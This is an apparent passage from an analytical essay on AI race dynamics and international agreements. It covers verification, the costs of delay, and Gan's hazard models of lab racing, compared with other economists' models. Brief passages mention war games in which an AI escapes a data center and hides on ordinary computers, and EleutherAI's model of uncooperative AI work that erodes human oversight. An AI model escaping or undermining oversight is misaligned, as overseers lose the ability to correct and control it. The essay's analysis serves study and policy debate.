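Verification helps because it lowers the defector's chance of winning. If inspectors notice a violation within days, the other country can respond before it has fallen far behind. Leaders' beliefs about the risk matter just as much. A leader who accepted Kokotajlo's view that loss of control is more likely than not in a race would never want to defect in this example. But Kokotajlo suspects that China's leaders don't take the danger very seriously, and the first row describes a government that sees no danger.

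Stability in this sense means only that neither country gains by leaving the agreement first. If a country expects its rival to cheat, it may race even though both would prefer to cooperate. Each government therefore needs both to verify the other's compliance and to convince the other of its own.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) argues that restraint becomes harder to verify as computing power grows, partly because a secret project needs less equipment as chips and algorithms improve. If a dangerous project required 100,000 chips today and half as many each year, it would need 12,500 after three years and about 100 after ten. Inspectors who could reliably find any site with more than 10,000 chips could enforce the agreement for little more than three years. Alexander expects that once dangerous AI can run on a university department's computers, no agreement between countries that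 distrust each other will work. Preventing dangerous AI from ever becoming that easy to run might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

The total number of chips also grows. In *AI 2040*, governments eventually limit growth to about one doubling a year, which would still multiply computing power by 16 in four years. Someone who secretly diverted 1% of the final total would have 16% as much computing power as the whole world had at the start. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity currently doubles every seven months. At that rate, 1% of the capacity after four years would exceed the world's entire capacity at the start.

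The researcher Tom Davidson would therefore restrict new data centers and let algorithms keep improving. If the agreement broke down, countries would need time to build more computing power before they could race at full speed. One commenter on the announcement thinks a similar policy could gain 15–30 years in many cases. Kokotajlo finds the idea reasonable, but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, while governments can destroy a data center. Existing alignment methods might also fail on new kinds of AI. A safe design might need ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one, which would be easier to supply if the world had built more chips.

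### Costs that a misalignment estimate leaves out

An agreement can cause harm even if nobody loses control of AI, for example through a conflict over enforcement. If China broke the rules and the United States destroyed China's new data centers, China could destroy American ones in return. By then, much of each country's economy would depend on its data centers.

Davidson doubts that the threat of retaliation would work, because a country that sees a rival break an AI agreement can still choose to protect its economy and do nothing, and the rival may count on that. A threat of nuclear retaliation is more credible because a country that sees missiles coming can expect terrible destruction whatever it does. Kokotajlo wants retaliation to do serious harm to the country that carries it out, so that nobody destroys data centers over an ordinary trade dispute. He accepts that governments might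 then let a risky project go ahead because it would *probably* be fine. The harm has to be large enough to keep countries from retaliating too readily, but the larger it is, the more likely a determined violator is to ignore the threat.

An agreement could also make authoritarian rule easier to establish and harder to end. Governments would gain new powers to monitor computing, and they might want more powers as dangerous projects became smaller. Technologies that appear during the pause could also help authoritarian rulers. In the scenario, voters press politicians to answer questions under reliable lie detectors. Kokotajlo acknowledges that rulers could use them to find disloyal officials while refusing to take the tests themselves.

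His main reply is that a race would concentrate power far more, in one government or one to three companies. This is persuasive if superintelligence is only a few years away, but weaker for someone who expects slow progress and easy alignment, because they would be accepting new government powers to prevent a smaller danger.

The handover in 2040 would also be very hard to reverse. Alexander explains that AI systems would refuse to launch nuclear weapons for anyone attempting a coup, while elected politicians and other leaders would still make everyday policy. If the systems were well aligned, this would prevent some of the worst abuses. But if a government had secretly given them its own political aims, they could protect that government indefinitely.

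The last major drawback is delay. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers the interests of people alive now. Most of them will die of aging or disease unless medicine improves enormously, and superintelligence might make that possible. Bostrom therefore compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

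About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million people, or 7% of everyone alive today, would die during a ten-year delay. Even if superintelligence ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, a delay that lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than seven percentage points would be expected to save more of the people alive today than would die waiting. The 75% and 15% estimates differ by 60 points. Only part of that difference would be the agreement's own effect on extinction, but an effect much smaller than 60 points could still justify a ten-year delay.

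A very long delay is harder to justify in this way. Each extra year would have to remove about 0.7 percentage points of risk, and McAleese's guess of one point a year is only slightly higher. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

Under Plan A, people would give up less by waiting for superintelligence, because they would have expert-level AI from the mid-2030s. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the plan might bring a cure for cancer by 2035. In the scenario, the American economy grows so fast that a citizen's dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. These forecasts are very optimistic. If growth were much slower, Plan A would still offer more benefits than a halt, but it would compensate less for the delay to superintelligence.

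### How close the two countries are to an agreement

The United States and China were holding talks about AI in late 2026, but the talks had not committed either country to limit capabilities, open its data centers to inspectors, or share control of the chip supply. The estimates of 15% and 7% assume much more coordination than this.

Friedman thinks the terms are an obstacle. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, probably the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. If the United States kept a decisive advantage, Beijing would see the agreement as an attempt to contain China. Kokotajlo replies that in the scenario the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but not in computing power, and that negotiators could change the balance. His reply answers the objection only if both governments would accept some version of the terms.

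He thinks China may become more interested in a deal if its leaders conclude that they won't catch up by default. He guesses that the United States is less likely to want one, because it is ahead. In *AI 2040* the United States begins by negotiating with China, but he would now have it regulate its own companies first. That would make its offer more credible and start the slowdown sooner, though China might catch up a little.

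Political opinion could also change quickly. Players in many of the war games agreed to shut down AI after a frightening incident, such as an AI system escaping from a data center, but by then it was usually too late. In three or four games, most data centers ended up switched off and an international group was planning a safer restart, while a rogue AI hid on ordinary computers and at least one of the two governments ran a secret project.

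## A model that turns speed of development into risk

Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project judged the risk of each trajectory directly. In a November 2026 preprint, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead calculates it from one set of assumptions about how fast labs develop AI and how quickly safety research reduces the danger. In his model, a race among three labs carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure he took from the AI Futures Project. If one lab almost stops, the risk falls to 57%, and a common rule for all three can lower it to 6%. Gan also took a second judgment from the project, so his results show what follows from those two judgments and can't confirm them.

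### From monthly danger to a probability

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and it can happen at any time during takeoff. Adding up its monthly hazard, λ, over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.386, because the chance of getting through safely is e^(−1.386), or 0.25. Halving H to 0.693 lowers the probability only to 50%. The same cut in H reduces the probability less when the danger is high, because avoiding one catastrophe often just leaves time for another. Cutting H by 0.1 lowers a 75% risk to about 72%, but an 18% risk to about 9%.

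### Capability, knowledge and hazard

Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI automates AI engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses top human experts in every field. Its rate of growth, F′, depends on how much computing power a lab puts into capability research and how much the lab's current AI helps. Quadrupling computing power doubles the pace. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start.

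A lab at full speed puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety research. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes the same split. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. Under these assumptions, takeoff lasts 18 months. F reaches one half after about 15 months, so the second half of the progress takes about three.

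Safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and grows with every month of safety research. The hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·F′]·e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is state hazard, the monthly danger of having an AI of capability F in use. The second, k(F)·F′, is step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger one. Total step hazard depends on how far capability advances, so going slowly spreads it over more months without reducing it. Both terms rise with capability, and safety knowledge, S, multiplies both by e^(−S). At the usual 5% share, about eight months of safety research halve the hazard of every later system.

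Gan chooses h and k so that the full-speed total is 1.386. He assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally, and that three-quarters of the total comes in the second half of the capability range. The hazard therefore rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. A whole month at the final rate would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe.

### A twelve-month pause, step by step

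In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a one-year pause at the start of takeoff. Safety research continues at its usual share during the pause, and development then resumes on the same path as before.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard at full speed | ln 4 | 1.386 |
| Safety knowledge gained in the pause | 12 × 0.0861 | 1.033 |
| Fraction of later hazard that remains | e^(−1.033) | 0.356 |
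| Later hazard after the pause | 1.386 × 0.356 | 0.493 |
| Hazard during the pause itself | State hazard of the first AI, falling as knowledge grows | 0.018 |
| Total | 0.493 + 0.018 | 0.511 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 1 − e^(−0.511) | **40%** |

Waiting adds only 0.018 because the AI in use at that point is still fairly weak.

The 40%, like the 75%, is an input. It is the AI Futures Project's judgment about a cap on risk that outside assessors enforce. As a modeling assumption, Gan treats that cap as a pause at the very start, during which computing power also stops growing. He then solves for how productive safety research must be to lower the risk from 75% to 40%, and finds that each month of it must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. If the same year were expected to lower the risk only to 60%, the figure would be about 3.6%.

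### When delay adds risk

Waiting an extra month allows more safety research, which reduces all the hazard still ahead. It also adds a month of exposure to the AI already in use. Gan's formula for the value of waiting a month subtracts the second effect from the first. The table applies the formula at four points in a full-speed takeoff.

| Time of the delay | Hazard still ahead | Hazard removed by a month of research | Hazard added by a month of waiting | Change in H |
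|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | −0.117 |
| Month 15.1 (halfway in capability) | 1.04 | 0.090 | 0.053 | −0.036 |
| Month 15.9 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.08 | About 0 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | +0.126 |

After about month 15.9, waiting raises the risk because the lab is running a dangerous AI and little development remains that could benefit from new knowledge. A lab that paused only after alarming signs late in takeoff could therefore increase the risk if it kept its latest AI in use. If it went back to an older model, as the company does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, it would avoid much of the added exposure.

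If safety research produces no knowledge, delay also adds risk at every stage, so neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would want to slow down.

Gan also calculates the best time for a year-long pause, which bears on the argument for waiting until AI can do more of the safety work. During the pause, the lab moves its capability-research computing power into safety research. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, the best time to pause is still the start, when AI automates AI engineering, because safety knowledge gained earlier reduces risk for more of the period that follows. If half of the early knowledge also stops applying to stronger systems, the best time moves to month 9.2. Waiting until then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at the start, which is a small gain given the chance that a delayed pause never happens. The model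 doesn't cover pauses before AI automates AI engineering.

### Why labs race

In the racing model, each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout takeoff. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a valuable business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth as much as the three businesses combined. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

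A lab that arrives a month later loses 0.25% of its expected value because the money comes later, and another 2.5% because a rival is more likely to win the prize. The delay is worthwhile to the lab only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard, H, by at least 0.0275. But each lab causes only a third of that hazard, so a month's delay by all three labs would have to lower H by about 0.083 before any one of them would choose to wait on its own.

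Under a common rule, all three labs wait together, so none loses ground to a rival. They lose only the 0.25%, so they would accept a month's delay that lowered H by just 0.0025. Racing labs would require a reduction 33 times as large for each month of delay.

Gan adjusted how strongly the prize rewards early arrival until racing labs chose to put 50% of their computing power into capability research, the share he had assumed for full speed. The race's speed is therefore also an assumption. But without a prize for arriving early, the labs would put in only 0.33%, and the risk would be 12%. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger its own research adds, the risk would be 33%. Competing for the prize and ignoring some of the danger reinforce each other, so weakening either motive would reduce the risk considerably.

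Publishing research could have a similar effect. If every lab released its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. This partly supports the open research in *AI 2040*. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would also benefit from the published research.

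### What restraint achieves in the model

| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab nearly stops and the other two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 69 months for one, about 20 for the others | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
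| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row corresponds to no added safety effort, and the second to a slowdown by one leading lab. The third fits a slowdown by all of a country's labs, because 12 months is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up. The last requires global coordination, since no country could spend nearly six years on takeoff while its rivals continued at full speed.

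Most of the drop in risk from 75% to 57% comes from the restrained lab. The risk would be about 61% if that lab's third of the hazard were almost eliminated while its rivals continued at full speed. The rivals' modest slowdown accounts for the other four points. The 57% therefore depends on the assumption that each lab causes a third of the hazard. If customers, researchers and chips moved to the remaining labs, one lab's restraint would reduce the risk by less.

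The 6% depends on assumptions about a 69-month takeoff. The labs' computing power would grow almost 3,000-fold in that time, but they would put hardly any of it into capability research. Each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of the remaining hazard. The final AI would then be about 1/80 as dangerous as the same AI built at full speed. If researchers ran out of productive ideas after two or three years, further delay would mostly prolong exposure to the hazard.

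The racing model also keeps safety research at 5% of computing power. Comparing the two papers shows that this assumption makes a year's delay look much less useful than it could be.

| Use of a 12-month delay | Share of computing power for safety research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Slower capability research throughout takeoff | 5% | 47% |
| Pause at the start, with computing power frozen | 5% | 40% (an input) |
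| Pause at the start, with capability-research computing power moved to safety | 55% in the pause, 5% afterwards | 15% |
| All computing power on safety for a year, then all that development doesn't need | 100%, then 87.5% | 8% |

Slowing research throughout leaves more risk than pausing at the start because the lab spends some of its extra months at dangerous levels of capability. With a pause, every stronger system also benefits from the full extra year of safety research. The 8% is for a case in which safety research is 31% less productive than in the other rows. Under this option, though, customers would get no service until takeoff ended after 30 months. No company could do that voluntarily and stay in business, and a government would struggle to impose it.

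### How the results change with the inputs

| Assumption changed | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule with no limit on delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5.8% |
| Full-speed risk of 25% | 25% | 3.8% |
| Safety research 25% less productive | 89% | 7.4% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 44% | 3.5% |
| Every lab puts 25% of its computing power into safety | 54% | 4.1% |
| Full-speed takeoff of 36 months | 75% | 4% |

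The risk in a race varies widely, but the risk under a common rule stays between 3.5% and 7.4%. The range is narrow because the labs in the model keep slowing down until another month would lower H by less than 0.0025, wherever they started. That threshold comes from a discount rate of 3% a year on their own profits, so the 6% is best understood as the risk that three profit-seeking labs would agree to take. The narrow range isn't evidence that coordination is reliably safe. Gan leaves out losses to everyone else, so a government that cared about its citizens' lives would go slower and accept less risk.

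In a race, labs offset part of any safety improvement by going faster. If safety research were twice as productive and the labs kept to a 50% research share, the risk would be 32%. But each month of delay is then worth less to them, so they raise the share to 95%, which raises the risk to 44%. They respond the same way to a rule that fixes only their safety spending. Audits that improve safety without limiting speed, such as those in the White House accord, could have the same weakness.

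In Gan's example, a regulator promises to cap each company's monthly hazard at about 1.6% and to limit the delay to 12 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no allocation of computing power can meet both limits.

Under some assumptions, the kind of race Gan describes does not exist. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, a 50% research share is unstable whatever the reward for arriving early, because a lab would do better by racing at full speed or by almost stopping. The 50% share is also unstable if the year-long pause leaves a risk above about 49%. In most of these cases labs still race, but at a different speed. However, when Gan halves the productivity of safety research and changes nothing else, he finds no stable outcome in which all three labs behave alike.

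His account of the race also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the shared danger would then push labs past a 50% share even without a prize. The median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys put the risk at 5–10%. Those answers were averages over all futures, so the same people might give a higher figure for a full-speed race, but the model can't represent anyone whose figure for that race is below about 11.8%.

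### Other models of racing

Other economists and AI researchers have modeled the race with different assumptions. Most didn't try to estimate the actual risk, but their models are useful for checking which of Gan's conclusions depend on how he set up the problem.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where capability varies between 0 and 2 and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

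| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk usually rises with the number of teams and with the hostility between them. If the five teams in the first column minded a rival's success half as much, the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. Information about rivals' progress is harmful here because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

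Gan also finds that the risk rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two labs to 81% with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed. In Gan's model, by contrast, each new lab brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find that beyond a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

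The agreement between these models makes the effect of competition more credible, but Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The models differ more on whether labs could slow down without a government. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to keep to the coordinated pace wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But his labs choose their research shares once and can't punish a rival that breaks its word. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises steadily, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above it.

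The firms' behavior depends on how dangerous it is to race past the threshold. The model expresses this danger as a rate per unit of time, like a monthly or yearly rate. In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the danger in that example is below 0.5, firms cannot sustain a slow pace. If it is above 1, a permanent race isn't stable, because a firm gains from a brief pause even if its rival never slows down. Between those values, both a race and a safe pace are stable, and the firms' expectations of each other determine which one occurs. Both firms would usually prefer the safe pace, but neither can reach it by slowing down alone.

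These firms can keep to a safe pace because each knows that speeding up would start a race. This deters them only if rivals would notice soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can hide their latest systems for a while, one can build a lasting lead before the others respond, so moderate danger may no longer be enough to keep firms at a safe pace. As a remedy, they suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Their results give more reason for hope about voluntary slowdowns than Gan's do, at least if leaders believe the danger is high and evaluators get good access.

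It also seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level once, so they can use information only to see when cutting corners would benefit them. Firms that can respond later can also use information to enforce restraint. AI companies compete over years and can watch one another, so their situation seems closer to the second case, except perhaps in the last months of a very fast takeoff.

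Gan's racing model assumes that safety knowledge only accumulates. In a model by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, people's ability to oversee AI can also deteriorate. The model divides the AI labor that builds future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Cooperative work helps people oversee the next generation, while uncooperative work makes oversight harder and leads to more uncooperative work. Some cooperative work also creates uncooperative systems by accident. People and cooperative AI find and correct some of the misbehavior, but it may grow faster than they can correct it.

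Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of all AI work, well above the 10% that the group somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. This share is not a probability of catastrophe. Halving the rate of accidental production would bring it just under 10%, as would making detection and repair three to six times as effective. EleutherAI admits that it treats all misbehavior as self-propagating, which isn't true today and may make the result too pessimistic. It also says that swings in how well misbehaving systems spread could make the danger much greater.

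If EleutherAI is right that oversight can deteriorate, a year of delay might be worth much less than in Gan's model, because researchers who relied on uncooperative AI could end the year knowing less than they thought. Delay would help most before AI did the majority of the research, which is another reason to prefer an early pause.

### What a model adds to judgments

Gan's formula can be used to check whether several estimates are consistent. Anyone who accepts 75% for a full-speed race and 40% after a year's pause, and thinks safety research will stay equally productive, should expect 18% after a two-year pause and about 3% after ten years. Kokotajlo gives roughly 15% for a plan that takes more than ten years. He can consistently hold all three views only if something offsets the benefit of the extra time. Returns to research might fall, the agreement might collapse, or much of the risk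 might come from the step from expert-level AI to superintelligence, which Gan leaves out. Kokotajlo worries about the last two.

The same calculation is relevant to the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland about how much an extra year or two could reduce the risk. A fall from 75% to 18% in two years would support Amodei. If Lifland accepted the 40% for one year, he would have to expect the second year to reduce the risk much less than the first.

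A model can also rank policies more reliably than it can estimate their effects. In every variation that Gan reports, a common rule leaves much less risk than a race, although the difference shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21 when the full-speed risk is 25%. The ranking holds only if safety research works. It also covers only the takeoff period and does not account for war, abuse of power or governments failing to enforce the rule.

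The model cannot, however, show how high the risk is. Its estimate for the race is the same figure Gan starts with, whether that is 75% or 25%.

Better evidence would require measurements, above all of how much danger a month of safety research removes, which Gan notes nobody has measured. EleutherAI makes a more modest proposal to retest older AI models with newer methods and see how much misbehavior the original tests missed. It has already found in Anthropic's published model reports that newer tests reveal more. Repeating this for several generations of models would show whether detection is catching up or falling behind. Researchers still couldn't convert the results directly into a probability of catastrophe, but they would have data on a process that Gan had to represent with a single borrowed guess.
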